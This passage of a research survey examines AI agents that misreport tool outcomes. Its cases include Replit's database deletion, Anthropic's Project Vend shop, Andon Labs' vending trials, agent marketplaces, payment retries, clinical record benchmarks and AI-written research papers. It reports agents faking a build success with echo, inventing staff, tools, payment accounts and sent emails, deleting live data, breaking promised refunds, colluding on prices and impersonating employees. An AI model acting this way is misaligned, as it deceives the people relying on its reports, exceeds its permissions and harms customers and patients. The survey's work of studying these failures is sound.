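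For a loss like Lemkin's, *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* recommends relying on logs, the state of the database, the deployment history and the backups rather than the agent's account. It also calls for the prompts and a record of any human approvals. The paper concludes that public accounts of the Replit case show such records probably existed, but the records themselves are not public.

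Even a genuine log needs careful reading. In the same frontpage thread, a user described an agent that could not get a program to build. It then ran this command:

```
echo 'Built successfully! The RegisteredComponents.h centralization is working.'
```

The `echo` command only prints the text that follows it. The log therefore contains a successful tool call and a tool result with a message that the build succeeded, but the agent wrote that message itself. Someone who searched the results for errors would find none, and would have to read the call itself to see that the agent had tested nothing.

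Reconstructions can also look like logs. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a study of how well records can explain what an agent did, includes a data file on the Replit case. One entry is a tool call with the command `DROP DATABASE production_db`, which deletes a database. The author rebuilt this entry from a public incident record, used placeholder timestamps, and marked the model's reasoning as opaque. The study explains this, but if someone copied the command without the explanation, readers would think investigators had recovered the original call.

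### What incident databases can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives the original version of Gupta's story, in which the agent overwrote all but one file. The wording is cautious, with "reportedly" and "allegedly", but the entry is based on a single article from WinBuzzer. An editor's note links to Gupta's bug report, where he is supposed to have posted the correction.

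The OECD runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from the news. Its AI-generated summary, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), reports "irreversible data loss". It combines the deletion with a security flaw that could let attackers copy data from a user's computer, and describes Google's urgent patches as a response to both. The patches presumably addressed the security flaw, since nobody had established what caused the deletion. A researcher counting confirmed losses from these two databases could count Gupta's files twice, though Gupta probably lost none.

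The number of entries in these databases can't show how often agents fail. The AI Incident Database groups a case with an earlier one if both have the same causes, harms and AI system, so a common failure may appear as one incident. The OECD's monitor depends on what interests journalists, who are more likely to cover a founder with a large following than a user who complains on a forum. Neither database counts the tasks that agents completed without trouble, which would also be needed to calculate a failure rate.

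Incident collections may also overrepresent sudden deletions relative to omissions that go unnoticed. A deleted database is hard to miss, and a dramatic apology attracts press coverage. A false success can't be reported until someone discovers it. For instance, an agent may falsely claim to have backed up a folder, which causes no visible problem until someone needs the backup.

Incident reports are much better at showing what is possible. One well-documented case is enough to establish that an agent can delete a live database along with the backups stored beside it, or that a user can be told data is unrecoverable when it isn't. The Cursor post also includes the faulty command, so programmers can test which harnesses would pass it on unchanged.

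Case reports are weakest as evidence of why an agent made a false statement. Lemkin wrote that the Replit agent had been lying. Its statement about rollback was false, but the agent could have made it either because it had no information about the feature or because it had been trained to end difficult conversations. An investigator would have to rerun the session with the documentation supplied and see whether the advice changed to tell these explanations apart.

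## Field trials in commerce: sales, refunds and payments

In a field trial, researchers put an agent in charge of a real business and can follow its messages and tool calls from the first day. After an incident, someone has to work backwards from the loss to reconstruct what the agent did. The trials so far are small, but they help to separate an agent's false reports from its ordinary bad business decisions.

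### Claude's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop was a small fridge with baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, change prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. It also had an email tool for asking Andon Labs' staff to restock the shop and for ordering from wholesalers. The tool sent no real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

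The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned the discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

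Claudius could have made all these mistakes and still described every sale accurately, but it also made false statements. For a time, it told customers to pay through the payment app Venmo, using an account that it had invented. Anthropic mentions no lost payments, but a customer who followed this instruction could have paid a stranger.

On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. The agent could talk to people only through its messaging tools, so it had made up the result of a tool call. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

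After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent, Claudius, tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where the team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and went back to normal.

The invented meeting happened to end the episode, but false reports can also persist. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so a false note could mislead it long after it could no longer see the original messages. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. Telling the agent that it was using email, when it was using Slack, may have contributed.

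### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a more successful business, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

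Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, so it's unclear from the trial how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. This should also reduce invented details, because the agent can use a tool result instead of guessing, but Anthropic measured profits, not the accuracy of what the agent told customers.

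Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash also made an arithmetic error in a message that Anthropic published. It reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

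People still prevented some of the worst outcomes. Claudius had no way to make payments, so a human checked every purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

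### Bad deals and false reports

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines run by agents based on six models, with more than 500 users. Total sales exceeded $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit. In one promotion, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent estimated that the promotion's orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and bring in $40. It described these terms openly to everyone involved, and it cancelled the orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance.

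The agents also sometimes gave customers false information, for instance about the status of special orders. Andon Labs thinks most of these errors were unintentional. The relevant message may have dropped out of the text available to the model, or the agents may not have used a tool to check. They usually apologised and corrected themselves when challenged.

A GPT-5 agent told an Andon Labs employee that it used a script to log in to Amazon, fill a shopping cart and stop before the final purchase, but it had no such tool. When the employee asked for details, it gave the script a name, `amz_cart_stager`, and listed its arguments and return values. When threatened with shutdown, it promised to stop preparing carts but never admitted that it hadn't been preparing any. The detail was no evidence that the tool existed, because a language model can write a convincing tool description as easily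 as a vague one.

Another agent, based on the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, was asked for the latest safety inspection report on a vending machine, but there was no report. The agent replied with an invented link, a summary that found no fire hazards, and a claim that it had emailed the PDF. Before replying, it had written in its reasoning, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." Missing information therefore can't explain the false claim about the email.

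| What the agent did | Kind of error | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Poor judgement | The purchase price |
| Sold $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Poor judgement | The terms of the deal |
| Invented a Venmo account | False detail | The shop's real payment details |
| Reported a talk with "Sarah" | Confabulated tool outcome | The message log |
| Claimed to have emailed a PDF | Confabulated tool outcome | The list of the agent's tools |

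Andon Labs uses other models to monitor its agents, but to save money it has these models read only short stretches of messages, and they often can't tell whether a statement is true. A bad deal is visible in the conversation itself, but a false claim to have sent a file looks like good service there, and detecting it requires checking the log.

### Larger businesses and newer models

Within about a year, Andon Labs had moved on to shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in 2026. The shop's agent, Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

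In August, the AI agent Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written the attendance policy, then forgotten it and needed a reminder to look it up. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports significant financial losses and attributes them to Luna's decisions. A new shop can easily lose money under a human manager too, so the losses alone are weak evidence about the agent.

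*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent called Mona, working for a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also emailed alcohol licensing officials under an employee's name because it expected them to reply faster to a human. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. The emails misstated who was writing but did not misreport what a tool had done.

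Newer models earn more in simulation. In Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, an agent gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending business. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017 and Gemini 3 Pro with about $5,478, according to Inc. In a later version with competing agents, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The competition makes that figure hard to compare with the earlier ones.

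Evidence from real shops is less clear, because the businesses and their customers differ so much. For example, reporters at the Wall Street Journal found ways to get free goods from the agent when Anthropic let them test the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend.

A more profitable agent isn't necessarily more honest in its reports. In one Vending-Bench run, Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six competitive runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) describes a simulated vending agent that told customers it would issue refunds and never did.

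An agent that says "I will refund you" and later decides to keep the money has broken a promise. If it says "I have refunded you" when no refund call succeeded, it has confabulated a tool outcome. The customer is out of pocket either way, but the remedies differ. Checking the agent's claims against the log would catch the false report at once, but it would catch the broken promise only if someone kept a list of promises and noticed that the refund was overdue.

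### When agents buy from agents

In the competitive test, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and emailed one another under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point, Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

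Opus 5 also invented price quotes from rival suppliers when it negotiated. Such a quote looks like a confabulated tool result, since the agent claims to have received an offer that no message contains. It also works as a bluff, and the profit motive makes a simple mistake less likely. The supplier can't tell whether the quote is real because it can't see the buyer's inbox.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents trading real goods with each other. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. No human approved the individual deals. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the items. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent invented an excuse for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home.

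Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. One buyer got the same broken bicycle for $38 from a Haiku seller and $65 from an Opus seller. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to how well an agent had bargained. The participants worked for the company and weren't trying to cheat each other, so a commercial market could be harsher.

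A purchasing agent may not compare offers carefully. In Magentic Marketplace (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft Research, customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and chose an offer. The models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Those models are now old, but this bias could help false claims spread, because an agent that accepts the first plausible offer is unlikely to notice that another seller's message contradicts it.

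### A $500 payment and a lost connection

In the office shops, human checks on purchases kept most errors from costing much. That protection disappears when an agent can pay by itself, and the number of public payment tools has grown about 34-fold in little more than a year. Suppose an agent calls a payment tool to pay a supplier's $500 invoice, and the connection times out before a result arrives. Either the request never reached the payment service, or the payment went through and only the reply was lost.

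| What the agent does | If the money had moved | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes failure and pays again | Supplier receives $1,000 | Supplier receives $500 |
| Assumes success and stops | Supplier receives $500 | Bill stays unpaid |
| Sends the request again with the same idempotency key | Supplier receives $500 | Supplier receives $500 |

If *p* is the probability that the money moved, paying again produces a double payment with probability *p*, and stopping leaves the bill unpaid with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is 70% and the supplier charges $40 for late payment, paying again puts 0.7 × $500 = $350 at risk on average, while stopping costs an average of 0.3 × $40 = $12. An agent that minimised expected cost would stop. But if it then reported "I have paid the invoice", the report would be false 30% of the time. About 10% of the simulated airline and retail conversations in Advani's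 audit ended in the same kind of false success.

An idempotency key is a unique label that the harness attaches to a payment request. The payment service stores the label with the result. If another request has the same label, the service returns the stored result without moving money again. The agent can therefore retry safely, whether or not the first request went through.

The key has to stay the same when a payment is retried. In the tool-call format shown earlier, every call has its own identifier, so a retry of `call_01` becomes `call_02`. If the harness uses that identifier as the key, the service will treat the retry as a new payment. Building the key from the invoice number avoids this. The supplier and amount aren't enough to identify a payment, because next month's $500 invoice would produce the same key. The service might then return last month's success message, and the agent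 would report a payment that never happened.

Keys can also expire. The payment company Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, so an agent that tries again the following week could pay twice. Payments through x402, the blockchain system described earlier, have a similar safeguard. Each signed authorisation contains a number that works only once, but an agent that signs a new authorisation gets a new number and could pay again.

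None of this helps an agent that assumes its payment went through, because it never sends a second request. If the payment failed, the bill stays unpaid until someone looks it up or the supplier complains.

### Who bears the loss

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early ruling on a chatbot's false statement, made by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not give it after travel, as another page on its website explained. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission", found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest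 and fees.

The chatbot had misstated a policy that Moffatt could in principle have looked up, whereas a customer can't look up a shop's payment records. A false report of a refund also harms the customer's legal position less. Moffatt needed the tribunal to hold the airline responsible for the chatbot's words, because the real policy gave him no discount. A shop that owes a refund still owes it after its agent falsely reports paying, so the customer's claim doesn't depend on the agent's words. The false report mainly adds delay and may cause further losses, such as an overdraft fee. Tribunals like this one don't set binding precedents, but a shop would find it hard to argue that the reasoning didn't apply to it.

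Britain's Competition and Markets Authority took a similar position in guidance published in March 2026. Under that guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent's dealings with consumers much as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent.

Who pays is less clear when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. If the agent pays a $500 invoice twice, the buyer can generally demand the second payment back from the supplier, since most legal systems allow people to recover money paid by mistake. But the buyer bears the loss if the supplier has disappeared or gone bankrupt. Banks may not help much. US rules limit consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but a transfer usually doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave someone the means to make it. It is unsettled whether this exception covers software acting on a consumer's behalf.

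The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form contracts without a human reviewing them. Anthropic therefore went too far when it wrote in its Project Deal report that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". The Act also lets a person undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it has no matching rule for a buyer whose own agent ordered the wrong thing.

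Recent law leaves largely unsettled who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal judge in California provisionally barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts in March 2026, and an appeals court then put the order on hold. The dispute is about whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into a shop's website, not who pays for a wrong purchase. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses such as a double payment.

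### What a signed mandate records

Payment companies are trying to prevent some of these disputes with better records. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, records what a user has authorised in digitally signed statements called mandates. In that first version, a cart mandate records the exact items and price that the user approved. An intent mandate covers purchases made while the user is away and records an instruction with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

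The signatures make later changes detectable. If a user approved one coat at $180 and the shop charged for two, the cart mandate would show the difference. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, relies more on prevention. It gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop and only up to a set amount.

A signature shows that someone used a particular key to approve particular words, but not that the user read the screen or that the agent understood the instruction. If the intent mandate is for "a warm coat for Norway" under $200 and the agent buys a raincoat for $150, the purchase is within every recorded limit, but the parties could still dispute whether the raincoat counts as "warm".

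A mandate also doesn't prove that a payment went through. After the $500 timeout, the agent might hold a valid mandate for the invoice while the supplier has received nothing. If the agent had paid twice, the mandate would help the buyer show that only one payment was authorised. Somebody would still have to check the payment service's records to find out whether the supplier received $0, $500 or $1,000.

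## Tests in healthcare: simulated patient records and reported errors

In the commercial trials, a customer who received a false report could eventually check a bank statement, but patients rarely see the records that staff use to treat them. Clinicians also routinely act on entries that a colleague wrote days earlier. Researchers have tested how agents handle such records, but only in simulations. The best-known real case of invented content in a patient's record probably didn't involve a misreported tool result.

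### What a clinical agent's tools do

An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, medicines and notes. Agents usually reach it through FHIR, a standard that lets different medical programs exchange data. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 14 tools. Nine search the record for information such as laboratory results or earlier notes. Four write to it, one each for medication orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments, and messages. The last saves files, including the agent's own notes. The test environment in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) also has nine tools for reading the record, but only three for writing to it.

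In a hospital, a pharmacist prepares the drug or a nurse draws the blood that an order calls for, usually without repeating the search that led to the order.

### MedAgentBench and its unexecuted orders

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of such agents. Two physicians wrote its 300 tasks about 100 patients, using de-identified records from Stanford. Half the tasks only require an answer, such as the patient's latest magnesium level from the past 24 hours, or −1 if there is none. The other half can require a new entry or order. In one task, the agent looks up the patient's last long-term blood sugar result and orders a new test if that result is more than a year old.

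| Model | Reading tasks | Action tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 85.3% | 54.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.7% | 71.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | 64.0% | 51.3% |

Nine of the 12 models did worse on action tasks than on reading tasks, and the model that did best on reading tasks was far from the best on action tasks. Scores have risen a great deal since then, and R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 92.3%.

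MedAgentBench never carries out an agent's orders, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that they go through. Restarting the simulated record server takes about 90 seconds, so the harness only checks that an order is in a readable format and then returns a success message. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, sent an identical order to two addresses on the benchmark's server, both of which agents had used. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other. In the benchmark, the agent would have received a success message in both cases. If it then told a doctor that it had ordered the test, it would have been accurately repeating a false result from the harness.

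Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks without changing the input. At the more random of two settings, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order in 43 tasks. In 26 of these, it ordered something on some runs and nothing on others, and in 28 it changed a code, a dose or a recorded value between runs. Current models may be much more consistent, but a benchmark that runs each task only once can't detect inconsistency between runs in any model.

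In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in correct runs, and the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. An agent could therefore pass by guessing which order to place without reading the result that justified it. Six open-weight models acting as judges were worst at detecting wrongly reported clinical values, and they did even worse on these when they could also read the agent's reasoning.

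### Longer tasks with real orders

PhysicianBench corrects the main weakness because its server carries out orders, so the grader can check for them afterwards. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, and take 27 tool calls on average. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks.

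Liu and colleagues sorted the failed steps by type, though they don't give separate success rates for reading and acting. Averaged over 12 models, 50.4% of these failures were in clinical reasoning, 18.8% in action, 18.4% in documentation and 12.4% in data retrieval. For the two leading models, the most common action failure was an "output gap", in which the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order.

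An output gap is a confabulated tool outcome only if the note presents the action as done. "Referral sent" would be false, while "refer to cardiology" is a plan, although a busy colleague might think the referral had been sent. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of note. Its main example is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes an urgent cardiology referral that Claude Opus 4.6 never ordered, but no referral was due yet, because the plan in the published transcript was to refer the patient only if her blood pressure remained poorly controlled after four to six weeks.

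The same run contains a clearer error. The agent retrieved a note that correctly said the patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency caused in her case by other medicines. It called the note "very informative", then wrote in its plan that she most likely had the primary form of the disease. It recommended a drug that patients with the secondary form don't need and that can raise blood pressure.

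### Missing, mismatched and misleading data

Stale and corrupted results led agents to fabricate in the general experiments, and several clinical studies have introduced similar faults. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, agents copied diagnosis codes from ten visits by one patient into that patient's record. The researchers then tampered with one visit and let the agents answer "UNKNOWN" if unsure. When the visit carried another patient's details, GPT-4.1 answered "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of runs. It never flagged a changed digit in the record number or a shifted age. GPT-5-chat flagged none of the mismatches, though it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. The task involved only copying, which may have discouraged checking, but copying a code from the wrong patient's visit could put one patient's diagnosis in another's chart.

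Patient records sometimes lack the data needed to answer a question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases. The systems investigated each case with read-only tools and answered yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The best system was right in 76.1% of cases. When the record did not support a firm answer, the systems gave one anyway 21.3% to 55.3% of the time.

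In one case, a patient with liver disease had become confused. Infection of the abdominal fluid can cause this, but nobody had sampled the fluid. Thirteen systems still gave a firm answer, and seven ruled out infection based on other tests. Three AI systems produced the benchmark's reference answers, which could favour similar models, although clinicians agreed with 91% of the answers in a sample with clear labels.

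*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added faults to MedAgentBench tasks and checked what had changed in the record. The faults included an outdated observation, another patient's data and a timeout that hid whether an order had gone through. Eight small open-weight models, one of them tested both with and without reasoning, failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of faulty runs on tasks they could otherwise solve. These are not rates of false reporting, because about half the faults were rejected requests or temporary service errors, and an agent that honestly gave up after one of these also failed.

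The timeouts recreate the problem of the $500 payment. In 60 runs, the order went through but the agent received a message that the outcome was unknown. Qwen3-8B with reasoning created five duplicate entries when left to itself, and 51 under an ordinary retry policy. The harm from a duplicate could range from the nuisance of a second blood test to the danger of a second dose.

A study from the Charité hospital in Berlin tested the newest agents. For *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 fictional cases in which agents had to record who knew about a finding, prepare a draft for a meeting of cancer specialists, or update a patient's follow-up. In a second version of 43 cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

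With only ordinary access permissions, the share of runs with a high-severity error, meaning one that could have immediate consequences for care, ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. The average was 14.9% without the misleading statement and 25.0% with it. The agents opened the document containing the statement in 83% of runs, equally often with and without a serious error, so in most runs with such an error the agent had seen the statement and misjudged it.

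Of 502 high-severity errors across all versions of the experiment, 55% arose when the agent reported the task complete and 45% when it wrote the record entry. None arose during retrieval, but the study counted only errors in statements and claims, so retrieval could hardly have produced any. Some of these errors resemble false success, as when an agent reports completion without asking about a contradiction over which side of the body is affected. Others are not confabulations. For example, an agent that copies the wrong side from a letter is repeating what its tool returned.

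The researchers designed the cases to contain traps, so the rates don't estimate how often errors occur in routine work. A Claude model also helped draft the cases, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage.

### How an old haemoglobin result could spread

These tests usually stop when the agent finishes, so they don't follow an error into later care. A hypothetical case shows what could happen next. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and a sudden fall can mean internal bleeding. A patient on a surgical ward had a haemoglobin of 124 grams per litre on Monday and 68 on Thursday morning. On Thursday, a doctor asks an agent for the latest value and a daily note. The tool reads from a copy of the laboratory data that has stopped updating, and returns:

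```
status: ok
test: haemoglobin
value: 124 g/L
collected: Monday 07:40
```

Only the date shows that the result is from Monday, not this morning. If the agent writes "haemoglobin this morning: 124", it has confabulated a tool outcome. If the tool had left out the date, the agent would have been much less likely to notice the problem.

| Step | What happens | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The agent receives Monday's value | The agent or the harness, by checking the collection date |
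| Note | The agent writes "Hb 124, stable", with no date | The doctor who signs the note, by opening the laboratory's own system |
| Order | The agent restarts a blood thinner and schedules the next blood count for Saturday | The doctor or pharmacist who approves the order, by looking up the result |
| Later records | Friday's note and a transfer letter repeat "Hb stable" | A nurse who notices a fast pulse, or laboratory staff who phone the ward about the 68 |

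The error is harder to catch once the note no longer includes the date. A pharmacist who reads only the note will find a good reason for the order. By Friday, three documents seem to confirm one another, but all three depend on one old result. The phone call is a particularly useful safeguard because it doesn't pass through the agent or its notes.

### The false summary in an NHS record

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and he and the nurse found AI-generated summaries in his notes. He then requested his full records and saw that the entry introducing the diagnosis was labelled "generated by Annie AI", a tool from the company Anima Health. Nolan (2025) reviewed his records and reported the case for Fortune in *UK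 health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*.

The man had been to hospital with tonsillitis around that time, but the summary described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City". An NHS representative said that a member of staff had noticed the mistakes but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Fortune presumes that the false summary led to the invitation. The timing fits, but nobody has published the steps in between.

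Annie most likely generated false text. Nothing in the report suggests that it called a tool and misreported the result. According to the NHS representative, Annie suggests codes and a summary for incoming documents, and a person reviews them. The address looks like a placeholder, so another possibility is that the software summarised a sample document and attached it to the wrong patient. Outsiders can't rule that out without the input document.

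AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, make similar errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three deployed scribes, found about 49 distinct cases in which a scribe invented a patient's identity. One scribe described a man who had given his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman", and called another patient "Gemzar", which is the name of a chemotherapy drug. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so these were errors in generated text, not false reports about a tool.

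### Evidence of harm to patients

None of this work documents a patient being injured by a made-up tool result. The benchmarks used simulated systems, so they could not have documented one. In the NHS case, the known consequences were a worrying letter and an unnecessary invitation, and a nurse caught the error quickly.

Such injuries may still have happened. If reviewers had checked 3,000 entries by agents in live records and found no harm, they could be fairly confident that the true rate of harm was below one in 1,000. The present lack of cases isn't based on such a count. It may mean that few hospitals let agents write to records, that clinicians catch the errors, or that nobody recognises them.

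Someone would have to notice that an entry was false, trace it to an agent and compare it with the tool's log to identify a case. The London patient could find the source because the entry carried the software's name and he requested his full records, but a missing referral or an outdated blood result would look like a human mistake.

Complaints are hard to classify for the same reason. One patient quoted in Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026) said information entered into Anima's triage system had failed to reach the doctor several times, and blamed the AI summaries. The summary may have left it out, or the doctor may not have read it. Older software has caused similar uncertainty. In *The NHS's digital blind spot* (2025), Grimes and Oskrochi describe a 2018 error in the document system Docman that forced staff to review thousands of documents by hand. They think it may have caused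 undetected harm.

### What medical regulators require

When Fortune reported the London case in July 2025, Annie was registered with Britain's medicines and devices regulator as a Class I device, the low-risk category that includes bandages and examination lights. According to Fortune, a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before it enters the record. An agent that filed its own notes would not meet that condition. Anima was seeking registration in Class IIa, which has stricter controls and may be the right class for software whose output informs decisions about care.

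In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from medical device regulation if it supports a clinician's decision and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that places an order itself does more than recommend, so it probably falls outside this exemption. Both countries' rules depend mainly on what the software is for, and neither provision specifically addresses agents that write to records.

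## Reviews of research done by AI agents

Readers of a research paper rarely repeat the work behind it, so when an agent both runs the experiments and writes the paper, they may build on a false report of a tool's result. Reviewers have compared more than 300 AI-written papers with their code or logs and found problems in a large share. Many of these problems are poor research or missing files. An error counts as a confabulated tool outcome only if the logs contradict the paper.

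### How a crashed run becomes a published result

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name from the company Analemma. One group of agents searches papers and code and proposes a hypothesis, which a planning agent turns into an ordered list of experiments. Another agent loads the data, runs the code on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) and saves the results. Writing agents then plot figures and draft the paper from the saved files, without seeing the experiments run.

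Suppose an agent in a system like this tests a new training method on a set of maths questions. The usual method gets 70.1% of them right. The agent plans three runs, and the log shows:

```
run 1: finished, accuracy 71.0
run 2: finished, accuracy 70.6
run 3: stopped, out of memory
```

The results folder also contains a file from an earlier trial, which scored 78.4 on a few easy questions. The agent finds three result files and writes "all three runs finished". According to the log, not all three did, so the agent's statement is a confabulated tool outcome.

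| Where the error goes | What it says or does | What the log supports |
|---|---|---|
| Results table | "73.3% (average of three runs)" | 70.8%, from two runs |
| Abstract of the paper | "Improves accuracy by 3.2 points" | 0.7 points, which may be chance |
| Another agent's notes | "Best known method: 73.3%" | 70.8% |
| That agent's next decision | Drops its own method, which scored 72.0% | Its method may be the better one |

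Once the agent has averaged the scores, the table shows no sign of a crash. The other agent's search works and it copies the figure correctly, so its own log contains no error. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a paper can look coherent because the same mistake appears in every section.

An attempt to reproduce the result might seem to confirm it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents tried to reproduce published studies. When materials were missing, agents that had the paper sometimes returned the numbers printed in it. If that happened here, a reader would find two sources for the 73.3%, but both would come from the same crashed run.

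### Audits of papers against code and logs

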